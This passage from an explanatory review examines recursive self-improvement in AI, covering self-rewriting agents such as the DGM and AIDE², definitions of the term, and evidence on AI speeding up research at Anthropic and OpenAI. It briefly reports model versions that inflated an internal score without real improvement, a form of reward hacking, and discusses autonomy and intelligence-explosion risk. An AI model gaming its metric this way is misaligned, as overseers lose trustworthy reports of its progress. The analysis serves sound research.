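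The wider pattern is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues call it "a qualitative pattern", not a measured law, and one person classified all the papers. Researchers can demonstrate gains only where they can measure them, so published gains would cluster around strong verifiers even if AI systems were improving equally everywhere. Even with a strong verifier, gains do not always last. The survey describes a model trained on code with a reliable pass-or-fail reward whose performance first improved and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero.

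Another result in the survey bears on Yang's objections. In one benchmark, twelve leading models judged 1,099 research proposals based on conference submissions whose soundness human reviewers had rated. The models judged the proposals too favourably, which suggests that they could not yet be trusted to choose research directions alone.

The other result supports the feedback-loop reading more. A-Evolve-Training, an AI system, ran the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks with no human in the loop. Partway through, it detected that new versions were setting records on its internal score without improving on an external one, and it began to count an unusually high internal score against a version. Yang considers AI weak at this kind of judgement. But the system needed the external score to detect the problem, and people had set its objective and the range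 of changes it could try.

Chen and colleagues also write that self-modifying agents in practice almost always evolve one sandboxed component, tested against a fixed benchmark, and that much of the gain comes from better engineering rather than recursion. To support the claim about engineering, they cite a comparison of 34 ways to use extra computing power when a model answers questions, such as taking several answers or staging a debate. The best method gained 7.1 points, at about 20 times the cost. This is only indirect evidence, because those methods don't involve agents rewriting themselves. The DGM's fixed-improver ablation is more relevant, and it also supports the claim.

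Chen and colleagues stress that none of the survey's arguments against runaway self-improvement limits what bounded loops can achieve with people directing them. AlphaEvolve's discoveries already make Google's AI infrastructure more efficient. Even if the bounded-search reading is right, AI could still speed up AI research a great deal.

### Did the agents find anything new?

Many of the edits these systems kept would be familiar to an experienced engineer. The DGM's string-replacement tool is so ordinary that people later included that function in the first hyperagent's starting tools. Another edit was to write several solutions and choose the best, which STOP's hand-written improver already did in 2023. AIDE²'s final agent summarises its history and chooses among its strategies with UCB, which Peter Auer and colleagues published in 2002.

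Even the rewrites that AIDE² proposed and rejected mostly resemble known methods. Srikanth and colleagues list ten representative kinds and could match nine to existing methods, including genetic algorithms and majority voting. The tenth treated repeatedly returning to the same solution as a sign of overfitting, and it scored below the best agent at the time by less than the noise.

A base model's training data includes a great deal about software and search methods. If the loop mainly tries out ideas from that data, its gains should fade as it uses up the useful ones. An agent that installs a better file editor is doing something that people have already done, whereas I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine was supposed to design things that people could not.

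The builders reply that their claim is to have matched expert engineers automatically. Zhang and colleagues contrast the DGM with agents that people had to shape by hand. Srikanth and colleagues say that AIDE² shifts part of the bottleneck from engineers' time to computing power. On this view, an edit doesn't need to be original, as long as no engineer had to make it.

This reply has considerable merit, because knowing that a technique exists doesn't tell you whether it will help. Majority voting is a respectable method, but in AIDE² it lowered the grade each time, probably because the extra model calls used up money that could have paid for more attempts. Few of the other proposals were kept either. Much of an engineer's work is finding out which known ideas help a particular agent at a particular budget.

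Recall of published methods can't explain all of the model's proposals either. The version of GPT-4 that Zelikman and colleagues used had training data only up to 2021, yet it proposed ways of structuring calls to a language model that researchers published later. It also proposed much older search methods, such as simulated annealing, which accepts some worse solutions early on to avoid getting stuck. The newer proposals may have come from applying old search methods to language model calls, but researchers often make progress that way too.

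It is harder to say which of the borrowed ideas produced the gains. AIDE²'s final agent includes a rule meant to stop it from choosing a solution that scored well by luck. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the held-out runs, it had never changed a choice. They concede that they don't know which parts of the agent matter and which are leftovers from earlier rewrites.

Starting from something that experts have already tuned is a more demanding test than starting from a deliberately simple agent. In one hyperagents experiment, Zhang and colleagues started from a grader for olympiad mathematics that other researchers had built. After 200 iterations, the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark had risen from 56.1% to 60.1%. It got better at recognising partly correct solutions and somewhat worse at recognising fully correct ones. The loop improved on expert work, but the gain was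 far smaller than those from weak starting points.

AIDE²'s clear win over Weco's own agent on programming contests is the best evidence that the loop can combine known parts into something better than one skilled team had built. To support the feedback-loop reading, the loop would also have to keep improving after it had used up what the whole field knows, and none of these experiments has shown that.

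## What a system must do to count as recursively self-improving

Researchers who agree on every result so far could still disagree about whether the DGM is an example of recursive self-improvement (RSI), because they define the term differently. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) reserved it for software that "gets better at getting better" and wrote that no working example existed. By that definition, there may still be none. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) use the name Skill-RSI for a loop in which an unchanging AI model keeps revising a program that controls a robot, a usage that would make RSI already routine.

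Experiments can determine whether an agent's changes affect how it makes later changes, whether it gets better at making them, and whether the gains speed up, but they can't settle which usage of "recursive self-improvement" is right.

Some definitions are still more useful than others. A definition can't support a forecast if it includes processes that nobody expects to lead to anything significant, and it can't serve as a warning if it leaves out a dangerous process. Two familiar procedures make good test cases. The first is hyperparameter tuning, in which a program tries different settings for a training run, such as how large a step the model takes after each mistake, and keeps whichever works best. The second is running a compiler, a program that translates source code into fast machine instructions, on its own source code.

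### Iteration: building on changes that worked

The loosest usage includes improvements that don't last. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, count a system as improving itself if it uses feedback to do better while people are using it. This includes spending extra computing power on a hard question, for example by generating several answers and picking the most common, even if the system is unchanged when it starts the next question.

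RSI requires at least iteration, in which changes survive and later rounds build on them. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, set four conditions for what they call recursive self-design:

- The target is an AI system whose code, prompts or tools are open to inspection and change.
- An AI-driven process proposes the changes.
- Results on an outside task influence which versions survive.
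- The survivors can serve as starting points for later rounds.

Li and colleagues judge that the DGM fully meets all four. They judge that STOP only partly meets some of them, because it edits just a short improver program. They rate ShinkaEvolve, in which language models mutate scientific and algorithmic code, lower because it mostly does not modify itself.

In their view, hyperparameter tuning doesn't count as recursive self-improvement because a fixed search process adjusts values within a space that people defined in advance. An agent that changed only its retry count would be weak evidence of self-design, whereas one that gave itself a new editing tool would be stronger evidence, because the tool changes how the agent works. This distinction is reasonable but blurry. The DGM's agents are Python programs, and the space of possible Python programs doesn't grow during a run, so the DGM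 also searches a fixed space, though an enormous one. One of the changes it kept, retrying when a patch is empty, is similar to changing a retry count.

More seriously, the four conditions don't require the modified agent to do any of the modifying. The DGM's fixed-improver version meets all of them. Its agents are open to editing, an AI edits them, benchmark scores influence which agents it picks as parents, and later rounds build on the survivors. Yet Zhang and colleagues built it as a control without self-improvement.

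Repeated revision can achieve a lot without changing the system that does the revising, as Bai and colleagues' experiment shows. They had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write programs for a simulated two-armed robot, read the record of what went wrong, and revise the programs. In each of eight controlled comparisons, revising the previous version led to a better program than starting from scratch. But the agent's weights, prompts, tools and method of diagnosis never changed. Bai and colleagues describe the recursion as "over the artifact, not over the author", and they don't claim that the agent got better at writing programs.

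### Self-reference: changing what makes the next change

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey*, Hao Wu, Fan Xu and colleagues (2026) count a system as recursively self-improving only if its gains make it better at producing later gains, so repeated optimisation alone does not qualify. They therefore look separately at whether a system does better on its tasks, whether it keeps its gains, and whether its procedure for updating itself improves.

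Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, make the difference precise with two equations:

xₜ₊₁ = U(xₜ, Dₜ; φₜ)

φₜ₊₁ = R(φₜ, xₜ, Dₜ)

Here x is the learner, meaning what the system can currently do, and D is the experience it gathers in round t. The improver, φ, is everything that turns experience into changes, including how the system chooses what to practise and how it judges the results. In the first equation, the improver updates the learner. In the second, the system also revises the improver, which stays the same in ordinary learning.

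Han and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to grasp objects. If it adjusts its grip after failures, x changes. If it detects that it has too few examples of objects slipping, changes how it collects practice data and keeps using the new method, φ changes as well. On their scale, L0 is an adjustment that disappears when the task resets, and L1 is a lasting gain in ability. At L2, the system must revise its own improver, and the revision must persist and govern later learning. L3 requires proof that the revision helps.

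In the DGM, most of the improver is the agent itself, so one edit can change both x and φ. In AIDE²'s main run, φ is a human-built agent that never changes. Srikanth and colleagues call this loop recursive self-improvement because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. That makes the loop iterative, but L2 also requires the rewritten agent to do some of the editing.

The self-reference requirement rules out most hyperparameter tuning, because the tuning program stays the same, but it allows some very modest systems. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) counts any retained change to the improvement mechanism, including its training configuration, as an update at the higher level. By that wording, a training program that adjusts its own step size and keeps the new value would qualify.

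An optimising compiler run on its own code meets the self-reference criterion, since it is both the program doing the work and the program being worked on. Yampolskiy supposes that such a compiler might make itself 20% more efficient the first time and 3% the second, and gain nothing after a few more rounds. Self-reference does not guarantee even a first gain. *Dalek* (2026) recounts that STOP's average score rose from round to round with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models, although the improver was rewriting itself in both cases.

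A strict requirement that a system modify itself also excludes too much. Good's ultraintelligent machine designs other machines and need not change its own code. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a research system made up of AI agents, people, automated tests and computing infrastructure could improve recursively even if no single program in it rewrote itself. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats the "self" in RSI as purely structural, which leaves open how much of an AI laboratory it includes.

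### Improver gain: getting better at improving

The short definition of RSI is that a system's gains make it better at producing its next gains. Self-reference alone doesn't meet this definition, because the revised improver must also be better than the old one. Han and colleagues' L3 sets out a fair comparison of the two. Both improvers start from the same learner, so that the new one has no head start, and get the same resources, so that it can't win just by using more. Independent tests then measure what each achieved, so that neither can win by exploiting quirks in the tests that guided its development.

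The ignition test in AIDE² compares an agent with the one that produced it. Srikanth and colleagues argue that the new agent should take over the outer loop only if it drives improvement better than its predecessor.

*AIDE²* (2026), an article by Noqta, a company that builds AI agents, describes Weco's levels of self-improvement. Level 1, "Net Positive", requires a sustained series of general improvements that compares well with human work at a fixed budget. Level 2, "Ignition", requires the improved agent to be better at making improvements than what came before. The AIDE² system reached Level 1.

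The two levels measure different things, though. Level 1 compares a loop's results with what people have built, so a loop can pass it with an improver that never changes, as AIDE² did. An agent could also pass the ignition test while improving agents more slowly than Weco's engineers do. Level 1 is therefore not a partial form of Level 2. The ladder still makes commercial sense, because a loop that loses to engineers at the same cost is hardly worth running. Noqta's article conflates the two levels. It says that each generation of AIDE² improved the product and not yet the process, then concludes that AIDE² shows an AI system "can improve its own improvement machinery".

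Duan, Liu and colleagues propose a five-level ladder in *The last AI built by humans* (2026). Bai and colleagues describe its first three levels as carrying out improvements, choosing a strategy and acquiring experience, and its highest as improving the improvement process itself. Han and colleagues treat these as levels of autonomy, which they distinguish from the strength of the evidence for improvement. An AI could do all the work of improving itself without help and still never get better at that work.

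A single better improver is also only one step toward recursive self-improvement. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes whether a robot's improver has learned to produce better training procedures from whether the improved improver can improve itself. To test the second, an experimenter lets it revise itself twice from the same starting point, once with the knowledge it gained from earlier repairs and once without. The version with the knowledge must produce the better successor, and that successor must also beat the improver that made it. This is much harder to pass than a test of whether an agent got better at its job, because an improver that has learned to fix robots well may still be bad at improving improvers.

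A compiler that compiles itself would meet even the improver gain requirement for a round or two. A faster compiler can compile more in an hour, so it would beat its predecessor under an equal time limit.

Requiring equal budgets also excludes gains from acquiring more hardware, which may matter. Yampolskiy says that a system that buys more memory has not improved itself recursively, whereas one that designs a faster kind of memory might have. This distinction makes sense for measuring skill. But AI progress could speed up without any improver becoming more skilful if AI systems earned enough money to buy more chips and used the chips for research that earned still more.

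### Acceleration: gains that grow

Yampolskiy's full definition is stricter than "getting better at getting better" because he also expects an RSI system to escape diminishing returns and make more substantial improvements over time. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adopts his levels and concludes that no deployed system has convincingly reached the highest. But his definition combines two properties, and a system could get better at improving itself (improver gain) without its improvements growing over time (acceleration).

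Suppose an agent writes a successor 10% more capable than itself, that successor writes one 8% more capable again, and each later percentage gain is four-fifths of the one before. Suppose also that the gains shrink only because the remaining improvements are harder to find, so each agent would still beat its predecessor if both started from the same point. Every ignition test would then succeed, yet capability would level off about 63% above where it began.

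If each successor were instead 10% more capable than the last, capability would reach 117 times its starting level after 50 rounds. Yampolskiy describes an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers that depends on this kind of assumption. Chalmers's proportionality thesis holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design the next generation. If the thesis fails, his argument no longer leads from slightly better machines to superintelligence.

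*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models recursive self-improvement with three quantities: how much a gain in capability raises later research productivity, how much harder progress becomes as capability advances, and how long an improvement takes to return as greater research ability. This delay affects how much time people have to respond to the same total growth. If each round took eight days, the length of AIDE²'s main run, 50 rounds would take about 13 months. If each round took a year, they would take 50 years.

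### How the systems measure up

The table applies the four tests to the main systems. Google's AlphaEvolve serves as a contrast because it mainly improves programs other than itself.

| System | Iteration | Self-reference | Improver gain | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | Yes: each round revises the previous improver | Yes: the improver rewrites its own code | Partly: it got better at improving other programs, but whether it got better at improving improvers is open | Not shown: scores even fell with weaker models |
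| DGM | Yes: new agents descend from archived ones | Mostly: agents write the rewrites, but a fixed step decides what to request | Suggested: it beat a version with a fixed improver, but the comparison had few runs | Not shown: much of the gain was catching up with known techniques |
| Hyperagents | Yes: new agents descend from archived ones | Yes: agents can rewrite the procedure that proposes changes | Open: the power to rewrite the procedure does not show that the new one is better | Not shown: improvement levelled off within a few hundred iterations |
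| AIDE² | Yes: each accepted rewrite is the next one's starting point | Not in the main run: a human-built agent wrote every rewrite | Tested, but inconclusive | Not shown: the main run used the same improver throughout |
| AlphaEvolve | Yes: later programs build on earlier ones | No: it rewrites other programs | No: its search procedure is largely the work of people | Not shown: its search does not feed back into itself |

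The AIDE² loop is not self-referential, although its paper has "recursive self-improvement" in the title. The human-built agent and the agents it rewrote share the same basic design, so Srikanth and colleagues could fairly describe the project as research agents improving research agents of the same kind. But a shared design doesn't make the loop self-referential. Even in the ignition test, the discovered agent stayed unchanged while it drove the outer loop, so the test involved one handover and not a continuing chain.

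The DGM does better on self-reference than AIDE² but has a weaker test of research ability. Ranking the systems by how recursive they are therefore gives a different order from ranking them by how well they do AI research.

AlphaEvolve is the hardest case to classify. Srikanth and colleagues place it among systems that optimise a solution to a given problem using a largely hand-designed procedure, and by that standard it is not recursively self-improving. But the infrastructure it made more efficient may help produce the models that a later AlphaEvolve runs on. If the "self" is all of Google's AI development, AlphaEvolve could be part of a recursive loop.

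### The definition that matters for an intelligence explosion

The test that matters for the risk of an intelligence explosion is whether AI development as a whole accelerates. *From AGI to ASI* defines recursive self-improvement as AI helping to research and develop better AI, which then helps even more. According to the paper, this could become explosive, particularly if systems can improve themselves fully autonomously over an extended range of capabilities. The range matters because an agent that only got better at repairing its own file editor would soon run out of things to repair.

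Full autonomy is a more doubtful requirement. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) describes the full ambition as a system that sustains its own improvement without continuing human intervention, given only computing resources, power and data. The essay compares this to biologists' seventy-year effort to create self-replicating life from ordinary chemistry, which has produced many of the components but not a working whole. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that the whole loop works because one part does. But AI progress could accelerate sharply while people still approved each step, as long as their approval didn't slow it down much. Autonomy matters more for whether people could notice a problem and stop the process.

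Passing a weaker test does not show that a system's improvement is accelerating, because none of these tests compares how fast improvers get better with how fast further improvement gets harder. For example, the DGM's lead over its fixed-improver version is equally consistent with gains that fade after a few more edits and gains that keep growing.

A system that fails a weaker test may still add to the danger. A laboratory could speed up each part of its work with systems like AlphaEvolve, none of which rewrites itself. A system can also qualify as recursively self-improving without posing much danger, so Weco can consistently apply the label to AIDE² while also saying, as Noqta reports, that it is "not near an intelligence explosion with the current system".

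## What the self is: model, scaffold or whole laboratory

The "self" in recursive self-improvement can mean the base model's weights, the agent that people build around a model, or the whole laboratory that trains the next model. Experiments such as the DGM examine the agent, while most forecasts of an intelligence explosion are about the laboratory. Results for one are evidence about the other only to the extent that the agent and the laboratory improve themselves in the same way.

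| The "self" | One full cycle | Length | Cost | What people do | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model writes training data, and training on that data changes the model | Under a minute for one trial with a small model; far longer for a large one | Low for a small model, very high for a leading one | Choose the material, the tests and the training method | Every trial needs more training, and new lessons can overwrite old ones |
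| Model plus scaffold | The agent edits its own code, and a benchmark grades the new version | About eight hours in the DGM | About $275 in the DGM | Choose the benchmark and write the outer loop | Testing each version, and the limits of the frozen model |
| Laboratory | The current model helps people build the next one | Months | A large training run, plus the staff and computing power for all the research behind it | Set priorities, judge results, and decide what to train and release | Computing power, and human review and judgement |

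The DGM figures are averages over its run on SWE-bench, with two iterations running at a time.

### A model that changes its own weights

The DGM's agents could give themselves new tools and instructions, but the underlying model never changed. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, which changes the model itself.

In SEAL, a model is given a passage to learn. The model writes notes on the passage, mostly statements that follow from it, and a short training run adjusts its weights to fit the notes. The adjusted model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Zweiger and colleagues try several sets of notes for each passage and train the model to write more notes like those that led to the best scores.

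The model was fairly small, with 7 billion weights. At first it answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised this to only 33.5%, and training on the model's own notes raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of practice at writing notes, the model scored 47.0%. Training on notes by GPT-4.1, a much more capable model from OpenAI, gave a similar score, 46.3%.

The rise from 39.7% to 47.0% is a small example of improver gain, because the model got better at producing the material that improves it. Changing the weights can also raise the highest score the model could reach with any scaffold, which editing the scaffold cannot do. But people supplied SEAL's passages, questions and training method, and each trial took 30 to 45 seconds even with a small model. When the model learned one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

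An agent that could edit both its scaffold and its weights would combine the two loops. Zhang and colleagues foresee DGM agents rewriting their own training scripts but did not test this.

### How much of the laboratory's work AI does

In a laboratory, people use each model to help build the next. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that for years, people have used one generation of models to write code for the next. In 2026 the models' share of the work rose steeply, and Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on it.

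Code is the easiest part of the work to count. In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. *RSI Is the New AGI* gives a figure of 80% for May, counting code that Claude wrote or co-wrote, up from less than 5% before the preview release of Claude Code. Anthropic produced these figures itself, and they don't measure who decided what the code should do. If a researcher spent a week choosing an experiment and Claude then wrote the program in ten minutes, Claude's share of the code would be 100%.

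Progress also does not increase in proportion to the amount of code written. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it can complete most of the work from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

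*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, explains how Anthropic made the estimate. The company collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its most detailed level. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and separate Claude models rated how automated they were on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

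The growth since February is striking, but a slightly more generous grader could have produced a much higher figure, because nearly two-thirds of the work falls in the category just below "led", where AI collaborates with people. The graders were also Anthropic models judging an Anthropic model's work. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor such figures.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the time people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The top tenth each used more than $7,000 worth a day, so in about three days each used as much as the DGM's entire run on SWE-bench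 cost. But running time doesn't measure how much the agents achieved, since an agent can spend eight hours on an approach that fails.

The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown too. People still intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text the agents produced, but that share would be small even if agents made many decisions, because a decision takes far fewer words than a program. However, OpenAI states directly that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

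### How much faster the laboratory is moving

AI could do most of the work at a laboratory without making it much faster, if the remaining work took up most of the time. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated that AI helped Anthropic about as much as having its staff work 1.55 times as fast. For research engineering alone, the estimate was 1.75 times. Redwood, an AI safety research group, made this guess from outside the company and had low confidence in it.

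METR, the non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had much better access. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Salvaggio says Anthropic commissioned the report. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR said it took no payment from the company but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

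METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

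The result depends heavily on how one analyses the benchmarks. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' ability, making the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

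Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed, more tentatively, that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thought that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

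Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Some of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it.

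Anthropic treats a twofold speed-up from AI as a warning sign. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up below that level. A private version, which METR read, was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

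This is the most direct evidence so far of a feedback loop in AI development, because METR measured the laboratory's pace and tried to estimate how much of the change was due to AI. The evidence comes from one company over one year, depends on a contested choice of benchmarks, and shows a single rise in speed. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation holds only if the acceleration causes further acceleration, which depends on the returns to AI research.

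### Salvaggio's question about the "self"

Salvaggio, a writer on technology, asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. He argues that every self-improvement loop needs an automatic signal that stands in for human judgement. A software test, for example, can replace a person who checks whether a program works. But something has to produce the signal and change it when the work requires a different one. Salvaggio doubts that current models can do this well for every part of their own development.

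He thinks running many copies of a model doesn't solve the problem, because the copies all come from the same training. Without new and varied input, they converge on similar ideas. He compares this to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker until only noise remains.

To support this, Salvaggio cites an experiment in which AI agents tackled research questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not read them. The agents had to design an experiment, run it and evaluate the results, and the researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work. The agents could do the engineering, but they made poor use of feedback and kept pursuing approaches that were clearly failing.

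If the self is a single model, this is a serious objection, since knowing when to abandon an idea is a large part of research. The objection is weaker if the self is a laboratory, because researchers there can tell an agent to start over or give it a different test, and the laboratory may still make progress much faster than it would without AI.

Several people judge the risk mainly by that speed, whatever the loop includes. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, told ABC News that the "really important thing" is that research gets faster as AI does more of it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The threshold requires progress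 to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating research. A laboratory can cross it even if people are still involved in every step.

Speed is the better guide to how much time society would have to respond. If models improved ten times as fast, governments would have the same difficulty keeping up whether or not people had approved every experiment. The boundary still helps predict the speed, because a loop that needs human judgement can go only as fast as people can supply it, unless models learn to supply it too.

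Salvaggio also doubts that gains on tests show much about research ability, and this doubt also applies to measurements of speed. METR's estimate covers clearly specified tasks, and training on problems whose answers a program can check has made models much better at such tasks. A laboratory could therefore double its pace on these tests while making slower gains in judgement. Lorica notes that it is unclear how well METR's findings apply to more complex work.

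### From the scaffold to the laboratory

Experts at a 2025 workshop, summarised in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, disagreed about what automating AI research would lead to. Some thought it could speed up progress dramatically, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Experiments with self-rewriting agents can help settle this only for the parts of research that the agents carry out.

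Epoch AI divides AI research and development into six kinds of work: deciding what to pursue, designing experiments and systems, building them, running them, analysing the results, and communicating. The DGM's work is most like building. Like programmers at AI companies, it writes code and tests it, though the programmers often have to write the tests as well.

Some work at AI companies is close to this. Anthropic needed software to run Claude on AMD chips, a kind of job that used to take dozens of engineers several months. Its model Mythos did the job in three days with almost no human help, according to a transcript of the company's 2026 investor presentation (Willison, 2026). The task was difficult but had a clear goal, and running Claude on the new chips would show whether the code worked. The DGM's success on SWE-bench makes such results less surprising.

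AIDE² is a better guide to laboratory research than the DGM, because its agents also choose experiments and learn from the results. But any models they train are much smaller than the base model inside the agent.

Even very large gains in coding can have a modest effect on a whole laboratory. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

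1 / ( (1 − p) + p/s )

Engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much a computer gains when one of its parts gets faster, and the same calculation applies to a research project. If coding took up 40% of a project's time and AI made it ten times faster, the project would go about 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the speed-up would be only about 1.7. The scaffold experiments are mostly about s, how many times faster AI makes a task. The share of project time taken up by tasks that AI speeds up, p, depends on how laboratories work, and it can grow as AI takes on new kinds of tasks.

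Training runs are the largest omission. The DGM's 80 attempts were cheap, but no laboratory could afford to train 80 leading models and keep the best. Researchers can test ideas on small models first, but an idea that helps a small model may fail on a large one, and they can find out only by paying for a large training run.

OpenAI expects that computing power may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, argues in *RSI Is the New AGI* that shortages of data and computing power are obstacles to recursive self-improvement. METR, by contrast, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

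AI can partly get around a shortage of chips by finding more efficient ways to train models. In Anthropic's presentation, co-founder Tom Brown said that a fourfold gain in efficiency would let the company train the same model with 25 units of computing power instead of 100. Such gains multiply, so with a fourfold gain and a twofold gain together, 100 units would do the work of 800. Brown expects Claude to discover these improvements entirely by itself in future, so that its research skill would directly increase effective computing power. This was a forecast to investors, and neither the DGM nor AIDE² tests it at that scale.

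Self-rewriting agents also give little evidence about whether AI can choose a research direction. DGM agents could not decide that coding benchmarks were the wrong target. A laboratory has to decide whether to pursue longer training or better data, and whether a disappointing result means the idea is wrong or the experiment was too small. The NeurIPS experiment that Salvaggio describes suggests that agents were still weak at this kind of judgement in mid-2026.

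The scaffold experiments therefore show only that AI can improve the tools for writing and testing code with little human help when a reliable test exists. The evidence that AI is speeding up whole laboratories comes from other sources, mainly METR's assessment, and doesn't depend on the DGM. None of the company figures separates the effect of self-rewriting agents from that of better base models or ordinary engineering.

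The two loops could still connect. If a laboratory's researchers used a coding agent that kept improving its own scaffold, they might finish the next model sooner, and a better model would make the coding agent stronger. The speedup would depend on how much of the researchers' time the agent saved and whether they had enough computing power to run the extra experiments.

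## Whether the agents become better at improving agents

Self-improvement is recursive only if it produces agents that are better at improving agents. If they are better only at the benchmark, each round starts from better code, but the agents are no better at rewriting it than the first one was. The DGM outperformed a version of itself in which the improving agent was kept fixed, which suggests that its agents did get better at rewriting, though that comparison had few runs. Later experiments measured this skill more directly.

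### Why a better coder may be no better as an improver

Many programmers who fix bugs quickly would be bad at improving an agent. On SWE-bench, someone has already found the problem and described it, but an agent that improves itself must work out from many failed attempts what is holding it back. It must then choose a change that will help on tasks it has not seen, without breaking the code that later rewrites will need.

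In the DGM, a separate model diagnoses the agents' failures, which removes much of the difficulty of self-improvement and leaves a task close to ordinary coding. Zhang and colleagues argue that higher coding scores demonstrate "the capacity for further self-improvement". This argument is weaker for a system whose agents must decide what to change. In their later work on hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues call the link between coding skill and skill at self-improvement a limiting assumption.

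### Judging an agent by its descendants

Wang and colleagues found that the link between an agent's score and its descendants' performance is weak, even when the benchmark consists of coding tasks. A mediocre agent may have much better descendants than a high-scoring one. Their Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) is designed to pick parents by how well their descendants are likely to do. Its name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley and his notion of a clade, an ancestor and all its descendants.

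Wang and colleagues call an agent's potential its clade-metaproductivity, or CMP. If the search always identifies its best agent at the end, the definition is

CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′) over all a′ in C(a) ]

Here C(a) is the clade of agent a when the search ends, U(a′) is the share of tasks that agent a′ solves, and E is the average over all the ways the search could go. CMP is therefore the expected score of the best agent in the clade.

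Nobody can calculate this in advance, so HGM estimates it from the tests that the clade has taken so far:

estimated CMP(a) = tests passed in C(a) / tests taken in C(a)

Suppose agent A solved 30 of 60 tasks and its three children solved 22 each, while agent B solved 24 and its three children solved 32 each. A has the better score, and the DGM's formula would make it nearly twice as likely as B to become a parent again. But A and its children together succeeded in 96 of 240 attempts, or 40%, while B and its children succeeded in 120, or 50%, so HGM would favour B. The pooled figure is also less noisy because it comes from four times as many attempts.

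Averaging a clade's results is an odd way to estimate how good its best agent is, since a clade with one excellent agent and many poor ones would get a mediocre score. HGM partly corrects for this by giving more tests to agents that are doing well, so their results count for more. It assigns tests one at a time and can stop testing an agent that keeps failing, whereas the DGM puts each new agent through a fixed series.

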